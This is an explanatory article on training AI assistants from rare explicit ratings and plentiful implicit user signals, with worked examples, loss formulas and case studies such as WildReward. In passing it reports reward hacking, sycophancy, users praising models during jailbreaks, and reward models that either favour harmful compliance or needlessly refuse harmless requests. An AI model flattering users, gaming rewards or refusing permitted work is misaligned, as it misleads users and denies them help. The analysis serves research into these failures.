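# Training AI systems on rare explicit feedback and plentiful implicit signals

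## Explicit and implicit feedback, and why they are combined

People who use an AI system provide evidence of how well it works. They give explicit feedback when they deliberately rate an answer or write a better one. They give implicit feedback through their behaviour, such as copying a reply into a document, rephrasing a question, or leaving a chat halfway through. Developers can train a model on both. Explicit feedback is scarce because it takes time to give, while implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret. Machine learning researchers have long studied how to learn from a little of the first and a lot of the second, and the spread of chat assistants has renewed interest in the question.

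### Definitions and a running example

*Explicit feedback* is a judgement that a person gives to evaluate or correct an output. An *implicit signal* is something a user does for another purpose, from which developers infer satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Both terms are standard in research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, products or songs. Jannach, Lerche and Zanker, in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, distinguish the two by the user's intention. A star rating is a deliberate assessment of quality, while a user who buys a product or replays a song does not mean to give an opinion.

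In a chat assistant, explicit feedback consists of thumbs up or down, ratings and rewritten answers, and implicit feedback consists of copying an answer, rephrasing a question and leaving. Implicit signals are more concrete in coding tools. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion plugin that logs a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if the programmer makes other edits or lets ten seconds pass. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, tracks whether its model's edits persist in the user's codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the resulting training signal is noisy and takes large batches to show progress.

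One imagined case will recur throughout. The developers of an assistant have 2,000 expert reviews. For each review, a specialist read one answer, gave a verdict on it and wrote a corrected answer. The developers also have 1,000,000 logged exchanges, 500 for every review, each with a user's prompt, the assistant's answer and whatever the user did next. If a review takes fifteen minutes, the 2,000 reviews take 500 hours of expert time, and reviewing the whole log would take 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person. The reviews serve as the *trusted set*, a small collection of examples whose labels somebody has checked carefully enough to treat as correct.

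### A difference of degree

Many signals fit neither definition cleanly. Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a message and attach a heart. This is a deliberate act, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls it implicit. The label makes some sense because a heart does not identify what the user liked, and users often leave one to end a conversation warmly. Even star ratings can have purposes other than feedback. Jannach and colleagues point out that a person may rate a film as a private reminder or to share the experience with others, and they conclude that the two kinds of feedback form a continuum.

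Typed complaints also blur the line between explicit and implicit feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant inside Google and observed that a developer's follow-up prompt often both gives the next instruction and reveals what the developer thought of the previous answer. A programmer who types "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" wants working code and isn't trying to label data, but the complaint is still a judgement of the answer. A more specific complaint would also contain a correction.

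Three properties of a signal matter for training: how rare it is, how reliable it is and how much information it carries. Whether a signal is explicit or implicit doesn't fully determine these properties. People often conflate them, assuming that a rare, deliberate signal must also be accurate and informative.

### Rarity, reliability and information

Explicit feedback is rare. Users put hearts on about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot. In the Google study, developers used the thumbs buttons on 0.6% of turns, while automatic sentiment analysis of their prompts found a positive or negative signal on about 8%. Nam and colleagues attribute the gap to people at work not wanting to stop and rate things. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 regular users of chat assistants, lists difficulty in verifying answers among four barriers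 to good feedback.

Estimates of how common feedback is also depend heavily on what researchers count. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset in which 38,992 of some 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, under 4%, contain feedback, much of it as uninformative as the single word "wrong". Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analysed WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations between users and ChatGPT, and classified 26.5% of user messages as renewed attempts with feedback. That category includes any message that refines or clarifies the original request, and the percentage is of messages rather than conversations. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise.

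The kind of answer also affects whether users leave a signal. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that users may copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a line of friendly conversation, however much they enjoyed it. An output's *propensity* is the probability that a user leaves any signal on it, and it varies for reasons unrelated to quality.

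Explicit feedback is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. In 2022 Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website with thumbs buttons and a menu of reasons for disliking a message. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) had three crowdworkers judge each sampled bot message and took the majority vote.

| User's reaction | Messages | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
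|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Disliked: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Disliked: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Disliked: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Disliked: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

A thumbs-up raises the chance that a message is good by only seven points compared with no feedback. A thumbs-down changes the odds much more, but the crowdworkers still thought about 49% of the disliked messages were good (this average weights each reason for a dislike by its number of messages). The *noise rate* of a data source is the share of its labels that are wrong. If the crowdworkers are right, it is roughly 10% for BlenderBot's likes and close to half for its dislikes. They may not always be right, since they had to guess what the user wanted. Still, a developer who took every thumbs-down as proof of a bad answer would be using very unreliable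 labels.

Users may not notice the difference between a sound answer and a flawed one on specialist subjects. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compared expert and lay ratings of advice about abuse through phones, accounts and other technology. Lay participants' ratings did not differ significantly between answers experts called perfect and those they called imperfect, and the participants agreed poorly with one another.

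Feedback also varies independently in how much information it carries. A thumb rating or a heart gives one bit. A one-sentence complaint can identify the fault, and an expert's rewrite gives the full correction. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much written comments can help. They inserted errors into good answers, so the correct fix was known, and asked models to improve the damaged text with and without a simulated user's comment. A small model repaired 42.7% of the answers without the comment and 77.9% with it, while a large model repaired 86.3% and 95.6%. Detailed feedback can still be wrong for general training. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that correction doesn't apply to everyone who asks for a pasta recipe. When the same team had a model sift real complaints,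 it judged that only 47.9% held for everyone who might ask the same question.

### How feedback trains a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that some continuations become likelier. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. The simplest way to use an expert's corrected answer is to train the policy to reproduce it. Most work on feedback instead teaches the policy which of several answers people prefer, and there are two common ways to do this.

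One method uses a *reward model*, a separate model that developers train to score outputs as people would. The policy (the model being trained) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because an unrestrained policy may begin *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what its designers intended to reward.

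The other route needs no reward model. A *preference pair* consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy on such pairs directly. Jin and colleagues use a version that also takes in a profile of the user; without the profile, the quantity to minimise for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

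Here *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ the better answer and *y*⁻ the worse one. π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β scales the term in brackets. At the start the policy equals its frozen copy, so the term in brackets is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse, the term becomes log 4, about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. If a pair is mislabelled, training favours the worse answer just as strongly.

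In the running example, each review that found fault with an answer directly yields a preference pair, with the expert's correction as the better answer and the assistant's original as the worse. Each logged exchange holds only one answer and one trace of behaviour, and somebody must decide what the trace means before either route can use it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) likewise contrasts the standard methods, which work well but need curated explicit feedback on every output, with ordinary conversations, which are abundant but come without it.

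### Random and systematic error

*Random errors* in labels do not depend on the content, and they average out as the data grow. *Systematic errors* lean one way for some kinds of content, and more data do not remove them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists both as problems with human feedback, because people make mistakes through lack of time, attention or care, and their judgements are biased in unknown ways on tasks they can hardly oversee.

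The first kind of error is random. Suppose the assistant explains billing either in numbered steps or in a paragraph, and that 70% of the stepwise answers and 60% of the paragraphs are good. If a logging fault flips one label in ten, regardless of the answer, the log will record 66% and 58% as good. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the stepwise answers still score higher. With 100 exchanges of each format, chance alone typically moves the gap by about seven points, which is enough to hide the difference. With 10,000 of each, chance typically moves it by less than one point.

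Suppose the assistant rightly refuses to hand over somebody else's medical records. Experts approve of the refusal, but users show satisfaction with only 20% of correct refusals, compared with 60% of answers that comply. More data would only make the estimates of these percentages more precise, and a model trained on these signals would still learn to comply. The percentages are invented, but Han and colleagues found a similar problem in practice when their model for predicting hearts sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores.

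The two sources are combined mainly because each makes up for a weakness in the other. 2,000 reviews spread over 50 topics leave 40 per topic, so an approval rate near 70% is uncertain by about seven points either way for each topic. The log can make these estimates more precise, but it would not show that users punish correct refusals. A few dozen expert verdicts on refusals would show this.

It also explains why the trusted set has to come from careful reviewers rather than from any user who pressed a rating button, because deliberate ratings have systematic errors too. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people one of six language models and a landing page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. The quality of the work people produced depended only on which model they used. Their first impressions of the model differed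 according to the description, and using it for three tasks narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The amount their impressions changed was strongly related to whether the model had met their expectations, but not significantly related to performance. A company that compares ratings before and after a well-advertised launch could easily mistake the effect of the advertising for an improvement in the model.

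Users can also give higher ratings to answers that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This finding is only suggestive, because the ratings covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. It is consistent with concerns about *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

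### Origins

Builders of recommender systems faced a shortage of ratings long before chat assistants existed. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a recommender for television shows that had no ratings, only records of what people watched. A viewer may have skipped a show because he disliked it or because he had never heard of it, and a television may be on while the person in front of it is asleep. Watching something more often doesn't necessarily mean liking it more, since someone may see her favourite film only once but watch a series she merely quite likes every week.

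Their method splits each count *r* into two numbers. The preference *p* is 1 if the viewer watched the show at all and 0 otherwise. The confidence is *c* = 1 + α*r*, and α = 40 worked well in their experiments. A show never watched gets *p* = 0 with confidence 1, one full viewing gives *p* = 1 with confidence 41, and a second viewing raises only the confidence, to 81. The training procedure multiplies each squared prediction error by *c*, so an error on a show the viewer watched often adds far more to the loss than an equal error on a show the viewer never watched.

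Where ratings did exist, combining them with behavioural data caused other problems. Some systems converted every action into a four-star rating, and Jannach and colleagues object that the many converted actions then dominate the real ratings. But Hadash, Sar Shalom and Osadchy (2018) stress in *Rank and Rate* that a user picks a film before rating it, so a model that learns from ratings alone misses everything the user passed over.

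Safety researchers encountered a similar problem because thorough human supervision takes so much time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that should satisfy a user who inspects its work for hours. Such an inspection is impractical for every training run, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. In the proposed framework, *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, the robot sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on all of them. It could ignore the other episodes, but it would then learn very slowly. To do better, it must find easily observed signals that predict the true reward, and learn when they stop predicting it. Sweeping a mess under the rug would make the office look clean but break the link between visible dirt and the true reward, which gives the robot a reason not to do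 it.

The paper suggested starting with simple control tasks in which a random 10% of episodes carry a reward. In the running example, reviews make up 0.2% of the log. Hu and colleagues had plenty of behaviour but no trusted judgements to check it against, while the cleaning robot has a true reward that it seldom sees. The developers of the assistant face both difficulties, but they can choose where to use their reviewing budget.

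They should first set aside some of the 2,000 expert reviews, because they will need untouched ones to test whether the log helped. Then, in roughly this order, they decide which behaviours to log, what label to give each one, and how to allow for users who leave no trace. They use the remaining reviews to find and correct wrong labels, then decide how much weight to give the rest of the log. Next they choose between training on both sources together, often by *multi-task learning* (one model learns several prediction tasks at once and shares what it learns among them), and following a *curriculum* (a planned order or changing mixture of data). They must also decide what to do with typed complaints and whether to use user signals as a reward.

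## Turning logged behaviour into labels

Before developers can train on logged behaviour, they have to write a rule that turns each trace into a judgement of the answer, such as "good", "bad" or a score from 1 to 4. The details of this rule can greatly affect both the labels and the model trained on them. Two teams that applied different rules to the same public source disagreed by a factor of two about how often users complain. In one experiment, changing 0.3% of the labels turned a reward model that usually scored refusals too low into one that often scored them too high.

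### From a log to training examples

Most published pipelines follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose the signals. Developers decide which behaviours to read, such as the user's next message, an accepted edit or the movement of the mouse.
2. Classify each user turn. A language model usually does this, reading the new message and often the answer before it.
3. Default to "no evidence". A turn with no clear sign of approval or complaint gets a neutral label, and the exchange normally stays out of training.
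4. Filter. Developers remove spam, unusable conversations and feedback that only reflects one person's taste.
5. Check a sample by hand. People label some of the same turns, and developers compare their labels with the machine's.

Suppose a user of the assistant in the running example asks why the March bill went up, and the assistant explains February's. If the user replies "I asked about March", the classifier records a complaint and the exchange becomes an example of a bad answer. If the user replies "When is the payment due?", they may have been satisfied or may have given up on the first question. The reply doesn't show which, so a well-designed pipeline drops the exchange.

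### What users write back

The most widely used scheme for sorting replies comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024). They adapted an earlier list of the ways people respond to a chatbot's errors, and added praise. One of them read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback, with 101 pieces in total.

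| Type of reply | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | "What I want to know is why March costs more" | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure that includes tax?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and gives a correction | "No, I'm on the annual plan" | 18 |
| Points out an error without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thanks, that's it" | 9 |

A request for clarification is weaker evidence of a fault than a complaint, since the answer may have been right but incomplete. Rephrasing is hard to detect because the message may not sound like a complaint, so the classifier has to compare it with the user's earlier requests. The scheme leaves out users who notice an error and carry on, because the log alone can't show that they noticed.

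Coding tools call for slightly different categories. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents, and sorted users' objections into corrections, rejections and failure reports. Users objected in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. They were open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so they may be more exacting than most users. It is also easier to object to a program that crashes than to a paragraph that is slightly wrong.

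### Counts from the same source

Two counts from WildChat show how much the labelling rule matters. Jin and colleagues found 26.5% renewed attempts with feedback and 1.25% praise. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from a larger release of the same collection and classified about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

The percentages have different bases because 27% of the messages Jin and colleagues counted were opening requests, which can't be feedback. Among follow-ups alone, their figures become about 36% for renewed attempts with feedback and 1.7% for praise. The estimates of praise are therefore close, but the gap in negative feedback is wider than it first appears, at about 36% against 17%.

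Most of that gap probably comes from how broad Jin and colleagues' category is. In one of their examples, someone asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there would interpret it. They count the second question as a renewed attempt with feedback. Peng and colleagues told their labelling model to require strong, explicit evidence, and gave "How does this apply to Y?" as an example of a neutral message.

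The labelling models were also given different inputs. Jin and colleagues gave theirs the opening request and the later one, but not the assistant's answer. This was enough to detect that the user was still pursuing the same task, but not to check whether the answer had fallen short. Peng and colleagues included the answer. The teams also used different OpenAI models (GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b). Peng and colleagues excluded queries of fewer than five words, which would remove many bare "thank you" messages if they applied the rule to follow-ups.

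A third count is much higher than either. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every follow-up by hand in 34 WildChat conversations, and their table lists feedback in 165 of 179 turns, or 92%. Nearly half of these turns came fifth or later in a conversation. Jin and colleagues found that renewed attempts with feedback made up 83% of messages after the fifth turn. A few long conversations can therefore dominate a count.

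If 600,000 of the million exchanges in the running example got a written reply, the stricter rule would yield about 102,000 complaints and the broader one about 218,000. The broader rule helps a developer learn what users want added to an answer. But it is a poor way to find bad answers, because the question about social classes doesn't imply that anything was wrong with the explanation of hoods.

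### How accurately models read replies

People agree fairly well about what counts as feedback. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Liu and colleagues measured 0.70 on whether a turn contained feedback, 0.74 when people also separated praise from complaint, and 0.60 when they chose among all five types and "no feedback". In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had measured 0.65 on the simplest version of the task.

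Machines have done much worse when labelling whole conversations. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a prompt with worked examples. On short excerpts chosen because they ended in feedback, it found 69% of the feedback. On their densely annotated conversations, it found only 36%, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained none. It was 41.6% accurate at judging simply whether a turn contained feedback. About 67% of the turns in that test did, so always answering "yes" would have been more accurate.

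They also report 55.4% accuracy for the three-way version and 49.0% for the six-way version. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 41.6%, because merging categories can't make correct labels wrong. The three figures probably come from different sets of turns or different ways of matching them. By all three, though, the labeller is wrong about half the time.

The wording of the prompt makes a large difference. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an open model, Mixtral, their list of reply types, it flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the 101 that a person had found. Without the list, it flagged 693, and none matched. Many were the user's original requests, which came before any answer. Asking for a confidence score didn't help, since the model gave its top score to over 96% of cases.

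These were weak models by current standards. Peng and colleagues inspected 200 labels from the much stronger gpt-oss-120b and described its accuracy on complaints and praise as high, though they gave no percentage. Models can still misread subtler signals. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested models on WildChat messages in which a user's new request implicitly contradicts an earlier requirement. The models often classified these messages as normal dialogue. A pipeline that misses the change might later label a response as bad for breaking a requirement that the user had dropped.

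Overall accuracy can also be high when the labels in rare categories are poor. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people checked GPT-4o-mini's labels for whether WildChat conversations had completed the user's task. Their sample of 300 conversations had equal numbers labelled completed, partially completed and not completed. One person agreed with the model's labels on 52% of the sample and the other on 39%. Reweighting the sample to match the full collection, where most conversations are labelled "completed", raised these estimates to 72% and 81%.

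If the three groups stayed about equal in size, the second person's agreement rates of 39% overall and 81% after reweighting imply that they accepted, on average, fewer than one in five of the model's rarer labels, "partial" and "not completed". A developer looking for failed answers would be training on those labels. The people also disagreed with each other, mainly about conversations with no real task, such as a user typing "Hi" and getting a greeting back.

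Baumann and colleagues were more careful. For each labelling task, they tested several models and prompt wordings against labels from human experts, then used the best combination on the full dataset. Filters also need checking against human judgement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove complaints that applied to only one user. A person who reviewed 165 of its decisions marked 86.1% as correct and 7.3% as wrong, and lacked the expertise to judge the rest.

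### Praise and complaints that mislead

All of these checks test only whether the system interpreted the user correctly. The user may be wrong about the answer, so even a correctly interpreted "thank you" can be a bad label.

Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to score samples of 1,000 messages for toxicity. In both WildChat and LMSYS, prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. When they read examples, they found users praising the model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were attempts at *jailbreaking*, or coaxing a model into breaking its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue.

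The jailbreaking result is less clear in WildChat. Liu and colleagues also rated how specific, complex and realistic the prompts were. Praised prompts had the lowest average quality score in LMSYS (0.18, against 0.31 for random prompts) but the highest in WildChat (0.33, against 0.31). They attribute the odder requests in LMSYS to people using the site to test models against each other. Praise is so rare in both datasets that a modest number of jailbreakers could account for a noticeable share of it.

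Some users complain when the assistant is right to refuse, so a complaint can follow a good response. Such cases are uncommon. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Even so, experiments with WildReward suggest that these cases matter for training.

### WildReward

Peng and colleagues built a reward model entirely from WildChat, with no preference pairs from hired annotators. They used gpt-oss-120b to rate each follow-up message on a five-level scale: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. "Positive engagement" means the user builds on the answer with evident enthusiasm, as in "Great point! What about the dynamic case?"

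They then made two changes to the labels. Because praise was rare, they relabelled a neutral message as positive if it was within two turns of a positive message and similar to it in content. This added 12,310 examples to the positive group, an increase of 29%. The team checked 20 cases and found that 90% supported the relabelling, but with a sample that small the true share could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. They also used gpt-oss-120b to identify about 572 complaints about justified refusals. After discarding the remaining neutral messages, they had 186,000 examples.

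These figures imply roughly 55,000 positive examples, close to 30% of the dataset, although only 1% of follow-ups in their first count were positive. Part of the increase comes from the broader category of engagement and from the relabelled neutral messages. The labelling instructions may also have contributed. When a user's message was unclear, they allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the answer itself, marking a good one as positive engagement and a bad one as rejection. These labels reflect the model's judgement and contain no evidence from the user. Peng and colleagues don't report how many labels were made this way.

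The four remaining levels become scores from 1 to 4. Each logged answer has its own score, so the method doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The reward model learns to estimate three probabilities: that the score *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training minimises an *ordinal loss*, which respects the order of the levels without assuming that they are equally far apart:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k\mid x)+\big(1-\mathbb{1}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

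Here *x* is the conversation with the answer, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model's three probabilities for an answer are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. If the user showed positive engagement (*y* = 3), the loss is about 0.72. If the user rejected the answer outright, the loss is about 3.32, because the model's estimates were much further off. When the trained model is used to score answers, the reward is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, here 2.6.

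Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight reward models trained on preference pairs. In most of the tests, the model picks the better of two answers. The table shows the version of WildReward with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beside the best of the eight other models on each test.

| Test | WildReward-8B | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
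| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward does best on the hard part of RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with a wrong one that is more attractively presented. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because real users complain about long, wrong answers. On RewardBench, WildReward trails seven of its eight rivals. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of user feedback, however, because WildReward started from Qwen3, a newer language model than its rivals were built on. A fairer test would compare WildReward with the same Qwen3 model trained on preference pairs.

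The same amount of data produced a better reward model when it came from ten times as many users. Comparisons with a wider gap between the two scores were also more reliable. When Peng and colleagues kept only the half of the comparisons with the widest gaps, accuracy on RM-Bench's normal part rose to 87%.

WildReward also scored answers for training a policy with DPO. During training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. Llama's average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, one of the eight rival reward models, scored the answers. The average reached only 58.6 when the pairs were prepared before training began.

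### The effect of 572 labels

To measure the effect of their two changes to the labels, Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version without them. The results differed most on two safety tests. One checks whether the reward model prefers a refusal to an answer when the request is sensitive, and the other checks whether it prefers the helpful answer when the request is harmless.

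| Training data | Correct on sensitive requests | Correct on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Both changes | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without correcting complaints about refusals | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the extra positive labels | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Neither change | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Correcting about 572 complaints, 0.3% of the data, raised accuracy on sensitive requests from 28.5% to 90.4%. Without the correction, the reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a refusal more than 70% of the time. This is the same systematic error as in the medical-records example, but it occurred in a real dataset.

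The correction lowered the reward model's accuracy on harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%, which Peng and colleagues pass over when they discuss the experiment. The model preferred a needless refusal in 28% of these cases, up from 3%. Average accuracy across the two tests still rose from about 63% to 81%. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on the product. A billing assistant gets far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, and a policy trained on this reward might learn to refuse the harmless ones.

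The scarcity of refusals may explain why so few labels had such a large effect. If refusals make up less than 1% of the 186,000 examples, as Liu and colleagues found for WildChat answers, there are fewer than about 1,900 of them. The 572 would then be at least 30% of the refusals in the reward model's training data, and correcting them could easily change how it scores refusals in general without teaching it which requests should be refused.

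The model gpt-oss-120b did the relabelling, with instructions to judge whether the assistant had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. Peng and colleagues write that it identified justified refusals effectively, but they give no error rate for this step. They checked 100 examples from the final dataset and saw little noise, but a random sample of that size would include an average of only 0.3 cases from the 572, so it almost certainly couldn't have revealed a problem with them. In the running example, an expert who spent fifteen minutes on each case could review all 572 in 143 hours. That is a lot of time compared with the 500 hours already spent on reviews, but a sample of 100 would take only 25 hours.

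### Traces without words

Most readers don't write anything about an answer, but developers can try to learn from their behaviour. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader's mouse and eye movements reveal which answer they prefer, in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. Their dataset covers 1,336 questions from 59 paid online workers. Each worker picked an unfamiliar topic and asked at least three questions about it, while a website recorded their mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of their gaze about ten times a second.

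For 695 of the questions, the worker saw answers from two language models side by side and chose one. The researchers trained a *random forest*, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the choice from features such as reading time and the furthest point reached in each answer. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Information available to the predictor | Accuracy | Gain in answer quality after DPO |
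|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze and basic text features | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse and basic text features | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse, gaze and basic text features | 64% | 0.19 |

The text-only row comes from a small language model trained on the answers. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the answers without special training, reached only 53%. The workers knew little about their topics and the answers rarely had obvious faults, so the text offered few clues to their choices. Mouse data was most useful with long answers, because readers had to scroll and the pointer followed their eyes. With short answers, the pointer could sit anywhere, and gaze mattered more.

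The gain from 55% to 64% is probably overstated. Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the examples on which they later measured accuracy. Accuracy was 61% with every feature included. Their workers also knew they had to rate the answers, so they may have read more attentively than ordinary users.

The last column of the table shows the results of training eight small language models on the predicted choices, used as preference pairs. The training used a variant of DPO that tolerates wrong labels and gives confident predictions more weight. A judge model gave their answers to 300 prompts a score out of 10, before and after training. Labels from mouse data raised the score by 0.35 (standard error about 0.05), nearly three times the gain from text alone. Adding gaze data made the labels slightly more accurate but the resulting models worse.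 Chang and colleagues suspect that noise in the gaze data harmed the longer answers.

Training on the workers' own stated choices produced a gain of only 0.11. However, those choices carried no confidence scores and the researchers trained on them with a different objective, so the result does not show that mouse movements are better evidence than a person's opinion. A small human check, covering 30 prompts and one of the eight models, favoured training on mouse and gaze together over training on text. It did not include the mouse-only labels that had done best with the judge.

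This design is limited for the assistant in the running example, whose log holds only one answer per exchange. When Chang and colleagues predicted ratings of single answers from the same kinds of traces, they could explain only about 5% of the variation. The traces were more informative about which of two answers a person preferred. The predictor also can't score an answer until somebody has read it, so it can label a log but can't evaluate new answers during training.

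Logs from coding tools can show whether the user kept the work. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code written by agents remained in what users saved to their projects. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, the share was 65.0%. The agents may have done better work in those sessions, or the users may have checked it less. Code from those sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per saved line as code that people wrote themselves, so labelling all surviving code as good would reward some of those vulnerabilities.

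## Allowing for users who say nothing

Most users leave no usable sign of what they thought of an answer. When the signal is a typed reply, developers can drop the silent exchanges and still have both praise and complaints to train on. Copying is harder to use because the log records when users copy an answer, but not when they read one and decide it's bad. Training a reward model requires both good and bad examples, so developers may be tempted to treat every uncopied answer as bad.

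That would mislabel many good answers. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain that an example may lack a label because it is negative or because it is positive and nobody labelled it. A patient whose record doesn't mention diabetes may be healthy or may never have been tested. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Learning with Extremely Sparse Feedback for Recommendation*, describe the same problem in short-video apps, where videos play without a click and many viewers neither skip right away nor watch to the end. They argue that positives mislabelled as negatives do far more harm than the reverse because they are far more common.

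How often satisfied users stay silent depends on the signal as well as the kind of answer. Typed remarks, for example, tend to be complaints. Nam and colleagues found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns with the Google coding assistant and positive sentiment in about 1%. Unless most of the answers were bad, satisfied programmers must have been much less likely to comment than dissatisfied ones.

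### Satisfaction and willingness to act

A simple model treats a copy as the result of two conditions: the user is satisfied, and the user is inclined to copy.

$$\text{copy rate}=\text{satisfaction rate}\times\text{propensity}$$

The model assumes that only satisfied users copy, so the propensity here is the probability that a satisfied user copies. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) used the same equation for recommender systems, where a user clicks on an item only if it is relevant and the user has been exposed to it.

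Suppose users are satisfied with 60% of the assistant's factual answers and 60% of its chat answers. Satisfied users copy half of the factual answers but only 5% of the chat answers.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Factual | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and copied | 300 | 30 |
| Satisfied but did not copy | 300 | 570 |
| Not satisfied | 400 | 400 |

The copy rates are 30% and 3%, so a model that treats uncopied answers as bad would learn that chat answers are ten times worse. Dividing each copy rate by its propensity restores 60% in both cases (0.30 / 0.5 and 0.03 / 0.05).

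However, the developers don't know the propensities. A 30% copy rate could mean 60% satisfaction with a propensity of 0.5, 30% satisfaction with a propensity of 1, or any other satisfaction rate from 30% to 100%. The satisfaction rate for the chat answers could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. A larger log would make the estimates of the copy rates more precise, but it wouldn't narrow these ranges.

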